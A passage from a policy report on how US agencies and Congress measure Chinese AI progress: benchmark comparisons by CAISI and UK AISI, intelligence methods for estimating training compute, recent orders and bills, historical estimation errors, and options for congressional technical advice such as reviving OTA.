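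Commercial rankings of the same model's general ability are less consistent. When the model launched in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and ahead of three leading American models on 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the company's Intelligence Index, although on a separate index it had taken only 93 days to reach the level of an American model (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). American companies had released new models in the meantime, which probably explains much of the change.

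### Disputes over the comparisons

In its 2025 headline, CAISI compared DeepSeek's best model with the best American one, which nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can download. For a business that wants to run a model on its own servers, gpt-oss is a better comparison because OpenAI released it with open weights. The headline did not reflect that DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's table and lost on the two hacking ones.

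The Kimi K3 report does not name the American models behind the 76.2% average. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI had scored Opus 4.8 at 38.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.7% on the same benchmark, much closer to Kimi K3's 32.2%. The testers' claim that Kimi K3 was well behind "the most recent" leaders still holds, but it was only slightly behind the leading American models of a few months earlier.

The testers also ran the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The scores therefore compare what developers in the two countries can build, but they don't show which product would help a criminal more. Scores also depend on how well the testers adapt their set-up to each model. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up to them. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used Z.ai's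 recommended instructions for the mathematics tests, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower.

Comparisons of cost vary even more. In 2025 NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI compared the same DeepSeek model with Opus 4.5 and found that it cost $0.28 per hacking task, about 98% less than Opus at $12.50. CAISI picked GPT-5.4 mini by excluding American models that performed significantly worse or charged significantly more per token. This is reasonable for a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model, but it rules out comparisons with expensive American models. Both bodies based these figures on developers' advertised prices, and a company that runs an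 open-weight model on its own hardware would pay a different amount.

The tests of political content that the AI Action Plan called for are one-sided by design. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the Chinese Communist Party's inaccurate or misleading narratives as the American models did, but this ratio doesn't show how often that happens. CAISI gave more informative results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American office using it in English would therefore encounter the problem much less often than a Chinese-speaking user. CAISI did not look for American political slant in the same way, and the results depend heavily on who writes the list of narratives. This is probably acceptable in a test for one kind of foreign influence, but it means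 the test can't show which country's models are more neutral.

CAISI also belongs to a department that promotes American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the 2025 results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The findings themselves were more specific, but many people will have read only the quotation. The later reports are harder to dismiss as promotion. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had lower costs than its American rival and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. An official who wants more money for defence may also prefer a small American lead to a large one, so political pressure could push the estimates in either direction.

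Outside testers mostly agree that the best open-weight models are some months behind in hacking. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, which is within UK AISI's range. The paper measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can handle, based on how long they would take a human expert. That length has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the leading closed models could.

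A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that models distilled without permission, meaning trained on another model's answers, only appear to match the originals "on select benchmarks". *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes this. Its authors tested models on security flaws that they had found themselves, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from. This was a single test, but because it was private, Z.ai is unlikely to have trained GLM-5.1 on the answers. CAISI later rated the next version, GLM-5.2, about equal to Opus 4.6 in hacking, so its rating differs from the paper's result by roughly one model release.

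The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes that distillation might also partly explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than its general reputation suggested. American developers block many hacking requests, so anyone copying their models' answers would collect few good examples of hacking. Testers can't confirm this from the downloaded files, because they don't include the training data.

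## Assessing foreign AI progress with intelligence

By the time CAISI can test a Chinese model, the developer has spent months buying chips and training it, and may already be training a better one. Officials who set export controls or plan defences want to know about this work earlier. Intelligence agencies can look for information a developer keeps private and combine it with what Chinese companies and officials publish. They also have far more money than CAISI. The administration asked for $81.9 billion for national intelligence in 2027, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, although nobody outside the government knows how much of that is for AI.

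### What intelligence can add to open testing

One task for intelligence is to count China's advanced chips. The Commerce Department has records of the sales it licensed. It knows much less about smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and chips made in China. For Chinese-made chips, analysts need to know the yield, the share of chips that work, which satellite photos of a factory can't show. A factory that starts 100,000 chips a month at a 30% yield has 30,000 to sell.

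Satellite images show a data centre's size, power lines and cooling equipment, but not whether its halls are full of servers or what those servers are doing. An intercepted message or an employee might reveal that, and also how an unreleased model did on the company's own tests. Secret test scores call for the same caution as published ones, because an engineer may exaggerate to a manager as readily as a company does to its customers.

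Procurement notices can show that a military unit wants a model to help choose targets. Analysts usually need intercepted communications or close observation of exercises to learn whether the system works and whether commanders rely on it. Theft is even harder to detect with open tests, because a foreign intelligence service could copy an American model's files and use them only on its own networks, leaving CAISI no model to download and test.

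Leaders' intentions are probably the hardest to assess, because the leaders may not have decided yet. A source in a ministry can report what officials are planning this month, but the plan may change after the next American model comes out.

### From a question to a briefing

Suppose the White House wants to know whether a particular Chinese company will, within six months, finish a model that is better at hacking than any American one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would first check the question against the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a ranked list of subjects that guides how agencies use their resources. If Chinese AI companies rank low, agencies devote few satellite passes and little translator time to them.

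The agencies then collect intelligence. The NSA intercepts communications, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency studies satellite images, and the CIA recruits people with access to secrets. Analysts can also read research papers, job advertisements, court records and company accounts, many of them available only in Chinese. These open sources are cheap, and an AI developer's papers often contain more technical detail than an informant could remember.

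Analysts have to check whether two reports that agree come from different people. They also compare explanations for the same evidence. A new data centre might be for training models or serving customers, or it might be a half-empty building that a local government subsidised. Power use can help distinguish these cases, since a long training run tends to use electricity day and night, while demand from customers falls when they are asleep.

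Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts use standard terms to state how likely a conclusion is. "Likely", for example, means a 55% to 80% chance. Separately, they can give a confidence level of high, moderate or low, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. They might judge that the company will "likely" finish the model by June, but with low confidence because the judgment depends on one informant. An official who remembers only "likely" would be surprised if the next report reversed the judgment.

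The finished assessment may go to the president as a short item in the daily brief or to several departments as a memo. For the most important questions, the National Intelligence Council can draft a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence community's most formal joint judgment. Agencies argue over the text and can record dissents. The process often takes months, so an estimate suits subjects that change slowly, such as China's capacity to make chips, better than a ranking of individual models, which would be out of date soon after the agencies agreed on it.

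### Estimating a foreign training run

Analysts can estimate how much computing went into a model by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the chips actually achieved (utilisation) and the length of the run in seconds. Take a hypothetical run with 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, working at 35% utilisation for 90 days:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

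In practice, the analysts might know only that there were between 30,000 and 80,000 chips and that utilisation was between 25% and 45%. The total would then be between about 0.6 × 10²⁶ and 2.8 × 10²⁶. The table also treats the length of the run as uncertain. It varies one unknown at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Unknown | Range | Total, in units of 10²⁶ | Highest total divided by lowest |
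|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 30,000 to 80,000 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Length of the run | 60 to 120 days | 0.9 to 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Utilisation | 25% to 45% | 1.0 to 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Chips and utilisation together | As above | 0.6 to 2.8 | 4.8 |

The number of chips matters most, so collectors should work on that first. One way to narrow the estimate is to measure electricity use. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 50,000 chips need 70 megawatts. A measurement of 70 megawatts, accurate to within 10%, would mean about 45,000 to 55,000 chips. The total would then be between 0.9 and 1.9 × 10²⁶, and utilisation would become the largest unknown.

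This check works only if analysts know which chips are in the building. If half of the 50,000 chips were Chinese ones with 40% of the assumed speed, the total computing power would be 30% lower. A developer may also reserve some chips for customers or smaller experiments, so the number of chips on the site is only an upper limit on the number used in the training run.

DeepSeek published enough about V3, its December 2024 model, to test the method. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter (a number the model uses to process a given piece of text) per token of training data. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the chips could have done at most 9.6 × 10²⁴, so utilisation was about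 34%, close to the figure assumed above. The match is approximate because DeepSeek did much of the work at a lower numerical precision, at which the chips run faster. It also depends on DeepSeek's own figures, which an analyst would want to confirm.

Even a good estimate of a developer's computing is a poor guide to what its model can do. If the developer has found a training method twice as efficient as its rivals', it needs only half the computing for the same result, and satellite images don't show training methods. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, can also reduce the computing needed. Computing estimates are more useful for ruling out claims. A company with 50,000 of these chips at 35% utilisation would need almost two years for a run of 10²⁷ operations, so analysts could dismiss a rumour that it had completed one since the spring.

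### What the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment says about AI

Congress requires the intelligence agencies to publish a yearly assessment of threats to the United States. In its assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor. It says China aims to displace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030 and is spreading the use of AI at home and abroad, helped by its many skilled workers, large datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. It also reports that armies have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and stresses that humans must stay in control of it.

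Most of this was already public. China's government, for example, published its 2030 goal for AI in 2017. The section on AI contains no figures for Chinese chips, computing power or models, although the agencies estimate elsewhere that the missiles threatening the US homeland will increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They also use "probably" and "almost certainly" in other sections but not in this one, so readers can't tell which statements about Chinese AI are well supported. The classified version may be much better, since the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more information in a classified setting.

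US intelligence agencies now give AI more space in their annual threat assessment. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares three editions and finds that AI is now a theme throughout. In 2024 the agencies warned that governments would probably use generative AI to repress critics abroad, and in 2025 they noted Russian deepfakes. In 2026 they said almost nothing about AI in disinformation or election interference, although Defense One reports that such material has continued to spread. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's analysis of the cyber landscape but criticized it for hedging on specific hacking operations already under way.

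### What presidents and Congress have ordered

Since 2024, two presidents and Congress have told the intelligence agencies to do more on foreign AI, and legislators have proposed further reports. The table lists the main tasks.

| Order, law or bill | Task concerning foreign AI | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Review intelligence priorities; list ways foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain | 90 days; 180 days | Rescinded June 2026 |
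| Trump's memorandum, June 2026 | Give priority to collection and analysis on foreign AI | None | In force |
| Intelligence authorization for 2026 | Write guidance against theft of AI; remove DeepSeek from intelligence systems | 60 days for the DeepSeek rules | Law since December 2025 |
| Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee | Assess the paths adversaries might take in AI | Report by 31 January 2027 | Law, but no public sign of the committee by 30 June 2026 |
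| Intelligence authorization for 2027 | Analyse the risks of AI exports | 90 days before Commerce grants a licence | Senate bill |
| China AI Threat Assessment Act | Produce a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese AI systems | 180 days after enactment | House bill, sent to committee December 2025 |
| China AI Power Report Act | Report on Chinese chips, computing power and models | 180 days after enactment, then yearly for three years | Senate bill |

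The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) concentrated on protecting American AI from foreign spies. It made foreign operations against the US AI sector a top intelligence priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024). But the review of priorities was due on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office, and the list of weak points in the supply chain was due three months later, so the next administration decided what became of both.

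Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. His replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collection and analysis on threatening foreign AI, from chips and models to how governments use and regulate them. This is closer to what officials need to measure Chinese progress than Biden's emphasis on theft. The new public text still provides for protection against theft, now through partnerships with willing companies, but omits the list of weak points. Trump set no deadline for the work on foreign AI and required no particular report, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the agencies have done it. He also ordered a classified annex, which may be more specific.

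The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which includes the 2026 intelligence authorization, requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign states, including which parts of the supply chain would help an adversary most. The ban on DeepSeek's app has exceptions for national security and research, so analysts can still study it. Congress also ordered a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese advances in biotechnology, but none on Chinese AI.

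The same law created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for advanced AI. Its duties include assessing adversaries' possible progress towards artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most tasks. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and the unclassified part of the committee's report must be public. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon in March for a briefing on its plans. A permanent team would be better suited to following fast-moving companies. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed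 a permanent Pentagon cell to monitor adversaries' AI continuously.

The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported on 20 May, would bring intelligence analysts into decisions on AI export licences. The Director of National Intelligence would have to analyse the risks of a licence and give the results to the president and the intelligence committees at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants it. If the department handles many licences, the analysts may start producing near-identical memos. A single analysis for each type of chip and destination would probably be more useful.

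The bill would also set up a three-year pilot, run by the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, to share intelligence with frontier developers. A company can repair a weakness faster if it knows which foreign service is exploiting it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in December, in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, that some cooperation of this kind has started without the bill.

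Of the two bills devoted to Chinese AI, the one that calls for a National Intelligence Estimate requires less information about technical progress. BillTrack50's *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025) summarises the estimate's subjects as biases built into Chinese commercial systems, foreign influence, surveillance and risks to civil liberties. Even with an excellent estimate on those subjects, Congress might still not know how many chips China has.

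Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner ask for that number in the *China AI Power Report Act* (U.S. Senate). They want to know how many AI chips China makes and at what yield, how much computing power its five most capable organisations have, where its data centres are and how many American chips have been smuggled in. The report would describe each important model's size, hacking ability and military uses, and the computing used to train it. The senators also ask about distillation, the Communist Party's goals and what Chinese officials do to avoid being surprised by AI themselves. The report would compare Chinese figures with American and allied ones where possible.

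The bill gives this work to the Secretaries of Commerce and State, who would only consult the Director of National Intelligence. The work must cover how well US export controls work, so the Commerce Department would be evaluating controls it administers. The bill's sixteen headings also cover humanoid robots and technical standards, and staff could spend much of the first 180 days on subjects that have little to do with frontier models.

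### The missile gap and the DeepSeek surprise

The United States overestimated Soviet missile technology in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American analysts had few ways to count its missiles. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the analysts relied heavily on estimates of what Soviet factories could build. In some forecasts, the Soviet Union would have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians spoke of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in the 1960 presidential race.

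In June 1961, a National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet long-range missile force at 50 to 100 launchers. The Air Force, which operated America's long-range missiles, argued for a higher number, while the Army and Navy argued for much lower ones. By September, new satellites had photographed most of the suspected sites, and the next estimate was 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

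The error came mainly from a lack of evidence, and better collection corrected it within months. The Air Force's interests made it worse, since a large Soviet force strengthened the case for more American missiles. Secrecy also prolonged the public debate. President Dwight Eisenhower had U-2 photographs that made him doubt the missile gap, but he didn't want to reveal the flights to settle it. An estimate of Chinese AI can fail in the same way if analysts count the chips that China's factories could make and assume that developers have them all running.

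In January 2025 the error was instead to underestimate Chinese progress. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. A week later the American chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Analysts could have predicted most of this from public information. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published V3, the base model for R1, in December. The V3 technical report gave the training cost that alarmed investors, about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had calculated it by multiplying 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still took it for the whole cost of catching up with American developers.

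Estimates of DeepSeek's hardware caused similar confusion. The company reported training V3 on 2,048 chips, while Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000. The figures are compatible because the first covers a single training run and the second covers the company's whole stock. An export control official needs both, and a competent analyst could have briefly explained the difference.

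It would be unfair to call DeepSeek an intelligence failure, because the public record doesn't show what intelligence agencies had told officials beforehand. Analysts may have issued warnings that officials were too busy to read during that month's change of administration. Either way, the government needed extra satellites much less than it needed someone who read Chinese developers' papers as they came out, understood them and could get a senior official's attention.

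### Making the estimates more reliable

Few people have both the technical and the regional knowledge this work requires. Biden's memorandum referred to "the shortfall of AI-relevant talent within Government", and intelligence agencies face the same pay limits and slow clearances as civilian agencies. An analyst who has followed Chinese politics for twenty years may not notice that a claimed training run is impossible, while a machine learning engineer who can do the arithmetic may not know which Chinese ministry's announcements matter. It is easier to put the two on one team than to find one person with both skills.

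Trump's June memorandum proposes two remedies: a reserve of experts from outside government who can help when needed, and a curriculum to teach national security staff what frontier AI can and can't do. Officials had until early October to begin both. The reserve is more promising for assessing a training run, provided its members already have clearances.

The intelligence bill for 2027 would help efforts to assess foreign AI in some ways and hinder them in others. It includes a fellowship at technology companies, but it would close the intelligence community's Foreign Languages Program and its framework for cross-disciplinary education. Individual agencies also train their own linguists, so the loss may be small. The bill would give the Director of National Intelligence several new AI tasks while authorising $568 million in unclassified funds for the account that supports the director's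 coordinating work, 16% less than the year before.

Secrecy keeps outside specialists from checking intelligence estimates, as it does with classified tests. The government could publish its estimate of a training run as a range, along with its assumptions about chips, utilisation and time, without revealing how it got the information. The China AI Power Report Act partly does this by requiring unclassified figures for the previous year's chip production and a forecast for the next. But agencies could leave out the most useful numbers, because the requirement is subject to the protection of sources and methods. The 2027 intelligence bill would make some outside help harder to get by barring the use of the same coordinating account to support analytic work by nonprofits that take money from foreign governments, with some exceptions.

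Intelligence estimates face the same political pressures as CAISI's comparisons, and commercial ones too. Developers who oppose regulation may prefer estimates that show a strong China, and companies that want to sell chips there can argue that China is catching up anyway, so export controls achieve nothing. Officials who designed the controls would like evidence of a growing American lead. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. Even if he never interferes, analysts know that their estimates may reflect badly on a policy their chief is responsible for.

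Congress has tried to protect analysts from such pressure. The 2026 law requires a yearly survey of objectivity across the intelligence community and training in how to report bias. It also orders five bodies, including the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, to run their own surveys for two years. Surveys can show that analysts feel pressure, but not which estimates are wrong. The 2027 bill would put the standards in Directive 203 into statute, so that a future director could not simply withdraw them.

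Managers could check whether analysts overrate or underrate Chinese AI by scoring their forecasts. Analysts can often learn within months whether they were right, because many Chinese developers publish their models and CAISI tests them. Before each release, they could record forecasts such as a 70% chance that the next model will match a named American one at hacking. Out of twenty forecasts given that probability, about fourteen should come true. If only eight do, the team is probably overrating Chinese developers, and its managers could find that out without asking anyone about political pressure. This method won't work for models that China's armed forces keep secret, but a team's record on public models would give officials some idea of how far to trust its estimates of secret ones.

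## Giving Congress its own technical advice

Most of what CAISI and the intelligence agencies learn reaches Congress only if the executive branch sends it. In 2024 the Senate AI Working Group, made up of two senators from each party, encouraged the executive branch to share the results of AI studies "in a timely fashion and on an ongoing basis". Two years later Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, was still calling on the administration to brief senators on its plans for testing frontier models (Giella, 2026).

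Even honest officials have reasons to be selective about what they tell Congress. An agency that wants a bigger budget will present its tests as a success, and an administration that opposes regulation has little reason to publicise findings in favour of it. Companies also have a financial interest in what Congress decides. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) argues that legislators who need to understand a technology shouldn't have to rely solely on "the sparknotes from a salesman".

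### What legislators have to judge

A bill on frontier models has to define which models it covers. If it covered only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, it would miss DeepSeek V3, the base model for R1, because training V3 took roughly one-thirtieth of that. Someone who works for legislators should do this calculation before they vote.

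When the House Science Committee worked on a bill about CAISI, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered and then withdrew an amendment to let the centre hire "a sufficient number of technical experts". To decide what number is sufficient, or how large the centre's budget should be, members would need to know how many people it takes to test a model. CAISI's managers know this best, but they also stand to gain from a high estimate.

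Witnesses' claims are the hardest to judge because members have only a few minutes to respond. An executive might testify that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An aide who knew this could pass a senator a note suggesting they ask the executive what happens when a user keeps trying.

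### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress once had its own agency for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created the office in 1972, partly because members felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts in disputes over projects such as supersonic airliners. The office started work in 1974.

The governing board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. Committee chairs usually requested the studies, often with the support of the senior member of the other party. The board or OTA's director could also propose one. The board then voted on whether to start each study, so a topic needed some support from both parties.

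A small team of staff ran each study, with help from contractors and an advisory panel of scientists, companies and interest groups. Dozens of outside reviewers might comment on the draft. The board voted on whether to release the report, but its members did not have to agree with the contents. OTA normally set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each without recommending one.

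A full assessment usually took 18 months to two years. By the end, OTA had about 140 permanent staff, plus temporary staff and contractors. It then cost about $22 million a year, or a little under $50 million in today's money, which is nearly five times CAISI's budget. OTA published about 750 reports and papers in all, on subjects from acid rain to nuclear war.

### What its reports changed

OTA's clearest influence was on vaccine coverage. In 1979 it calculated that vaccinating people over 65 against pneumococcal pneumonia would cost only about $1,000 for each year of healthy life gained. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, did not pay for preventive vaccines at the time, but Congress added this one in 1980. Doctors also supported the change, but OTA had supplied a cost estimate directly relevant to the decision.

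In 1983, the year President Ronald Reagan tried to expand the use of lie detectors on government employees, an OTA review found little scientific evidence that the tests could screen large numbers of people for dishonesty. Legislators cited the review for years, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors. Unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned for the ban, so the review probably strengthened a case that already had supporters. OTA's defenders also credit it with saving $368 million on computers for the Social Security Administration, though nobody can know what the agency would have bought otherwise.

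The office's work on missile defence is the closest parallel to evaluating frontier AI, because the office had to assess a secret and unproven technology that the president favoured. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote in an OTA paper that a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to be a basis for national policy. The Pentagon demanded that OTA withdraw the paper. OTA asked outside experts to review it and then stood by it.

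A longer study, written with access to classified information, followed in 1988. It warned that the system's software might fail catastrophically the first time it was needed in a war. The Pentagon's secrecy review delayed the public version, which came out with chapters missing. Congress gave the programme less money than Reagan wanted, but it had heard similar doubts from other physicists, so the office's reports may not have decided the budget. The episode is better evidence that a congressional office could contradict the Pentagon and survive.

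### Closure and attempts at revival

Critics accused OTA of being slow and biased. They were often right that it was slow, since a committee might vote before OTA finished a two-year study. OTA's staff partly made up for this with briefings, testimony and short papers drawn from work in progress.

The charge of bias dates from OTA's first years, when some Republicans thought that Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, treated the office as his own staff. The missile defence papers revived the charge. John Gibbons, who ran OTA from 1979, was careful to work with both parties, but he left in 1993 to become President Bill Clinton's science adviser, which is unlikely to have reassured those who suspected OTA of bias.

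Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink Congress's own bureaucracy. They cut House committee staff by about a third and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which accounted for about 1% of what Congress spent on itself. OTA closed in September 1995. Speaker Newt Gingrich preferred members to consult scientists directly, and other Republicans said that existing agencies could do the work. The political scientist Bruce Bimber later argued that OTA had survived as long as it did by staying neutral, but its neutrality also meant that few members needed it enough to fight for it.

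Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen OTA by funding it. In 2018 the House rejected a proposal to do so by 217 votes to 195. The following year House appropriators included $6 million for the office, but the Senate did not agree. Brookings' *It is time to restore the US Office of Technology Assessment* called for reopening the office before ChatGPT launched, so the campaign predates the current concern about AI.

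Obernolte, a Republican, and four House Democrats introduced the latest bill, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, in autumn 2026. Rep. Don Beyer's office describes it as the work of a bipartisan coalition in *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), a group of organisations asked the four leaders of Congress on 19 November to restart OTA. R Street's involvement is notable because it favours free markets and limited government, and OTA's opponents used similar principles to justify closing it in 1995.

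### What Congress has now

The table compares OTA with the help available today. Staff numbers are approximate, and the times are typical rather than guaranteed.

| Source of advice | Size | Time to answer | Access to secret material |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, until 1995 | 140 permanent staff | 18 months to two years for a full study | Cleared staff, who wrote some classified reports |
| GAO's science and technology team | More than 100 | A year or more for a full study, less for a short brief | Cleared staff and a legal right to most agency records |
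| Congressional Research Service | 600, on all subjects | Hours to weeks | Some cleared staff, but public reports use open sources |
| Committee staff | Often only a few people who work on AI | Hours or days | Best on the intelligence and defence committees |
| Technology fellows | Usually one per office | Hours or days, for a term of about a year | Often none |

GAO set up its science and technology team in 2019, partly to fill the gap that OTA had left. The team writes technology assessments, which resemble OTA's reports, and two-page explainers. GAO's main advantage is its legal right to agency records, but agencies don't always cooperate. OPM recently refused to meet GAO's auditors, and intelligence agencies have resisted its requests for decades. GAO generally can't make a private company show it an unreleased model.

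The Congressional Research Service is much faster and answers tens of thousands of requests a year. Requests are confidential, so members can ask basic questions, such as what a token is, without publicly admitting they don't know. But its analysts don't recommend policies, and they work mostly from published material, so they will have less to work with if CAISI stops publishing.

Committee staff have the most direct influence because they draft bills and prepare members' questions. But responsibility for AI is spread across many committees. *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) lists, for example, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology and a House Judiciary subcommittee whose work includes AI, copyright and the courts. Congress would need many machine learning specialists if each committee hired its own, and most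 would have nobody nearby to check their work.

Fellowships are a cheap way to get specialists into congressional offices. TechCongress has placed technologists with members and committees since 2016, usually for a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places people who know about AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow can quickly tell a senator that a bill's definition of a model makes no sense. But congressional fellows, like those in executive agencies, often leave just as they have learned the job.

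The main objection to fellowships is that outside donors pay for them. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to people who worry about catastrophic AI risk, was paying for Horizon fellows in offices that worked on AI policy. The funder's main donor had also invested in Anthropic. Horizon replied that its funders don't choose or direct the fellows. This is probably true, but a programme can still influence policy by selecting people who already care about certain risks. Congress could avoid the problem by paying for the fellows itself, which would cost a few million dollars a year.

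Less training is available for existing staff. The AI Training Act covers executive agencies, not Congress, so congressional staff depend on voluntary courses such as the short boot camp Stanford has run since 2022.

### Hearings, forums and secret briefings

Members of Congress can question witnesses in public hearings and, if necessary, subpoena them. But each member gets about five minutes, and many use the time to raise a subject of their own. At a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable with AI executives and academics, members asked about fake pornography, models that might refuse to carry out lethal military orders, and energy use, according to an article on Rep. Min's website. These are reasonable concerns, but nobody can examine a company's evidence on any of them in a few minutes.

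The Senate tried a different format in 2023. Schumer's bipartisan working group first held three closed briefings with academics and with defence and other government officials. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said the aim was to make senators comfortable with AI so that "it's not a boogeyman", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. Schumer then held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December, with more than 150 participants, including the heads of the largest AI companies. He defended the pace by saying "if you move too quickly, you may screw it up", according to News From The States' *U.S. Senate to examine AI’s wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*.

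The forums led to a 31-page roadmap in May 2024, which mostly asked existing committees to consider legislation. Congress passed no general AI law that year. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, had objected in 2023 to the off-the-record meetings. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls Schumer's decision to do much of the work in private "a consequential mistake". Closed meetings make it easier for senators to ask elementary questions, but also for executives to exaggerate, because experts outside the room can't hear their claims and correct them.

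This problem is worse in classified briefings. Members of Congress don't need a security clearance, but their aides do, and most aides in members' own offices lack the highest clearances. When a senator hears that a model passed the NSA's threshold, there may therefore be no adviser present who can ask about the baseline or the number of attempts. Afterwards, the senator can't discuss the result with an outside expert. Because EO 14409 made the main hacking benchmark secret, Congress will probably learn the benchmark's most important results in these briefings.

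### The proposed Senate committee on AI

In September 2026 two Democratic senators separately proposed a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico said that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up, according to Keith (2026) in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to both parties' leaders with a more detailed plan. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office, describes a committee with members and leaders from both parties, the power to issue subpoenas and a duty to recommend legislation. The committee would start work with the new Congress in January 2027.

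The idea became part of a leadership contest after Democrats won the Senate in November. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for majority leader and made AI a central issue. He told reporters that "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the risks (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). On the same day, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado sent both candidates a letter asking for their plans. He suggested adding a select committee alongside the existing committees, with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

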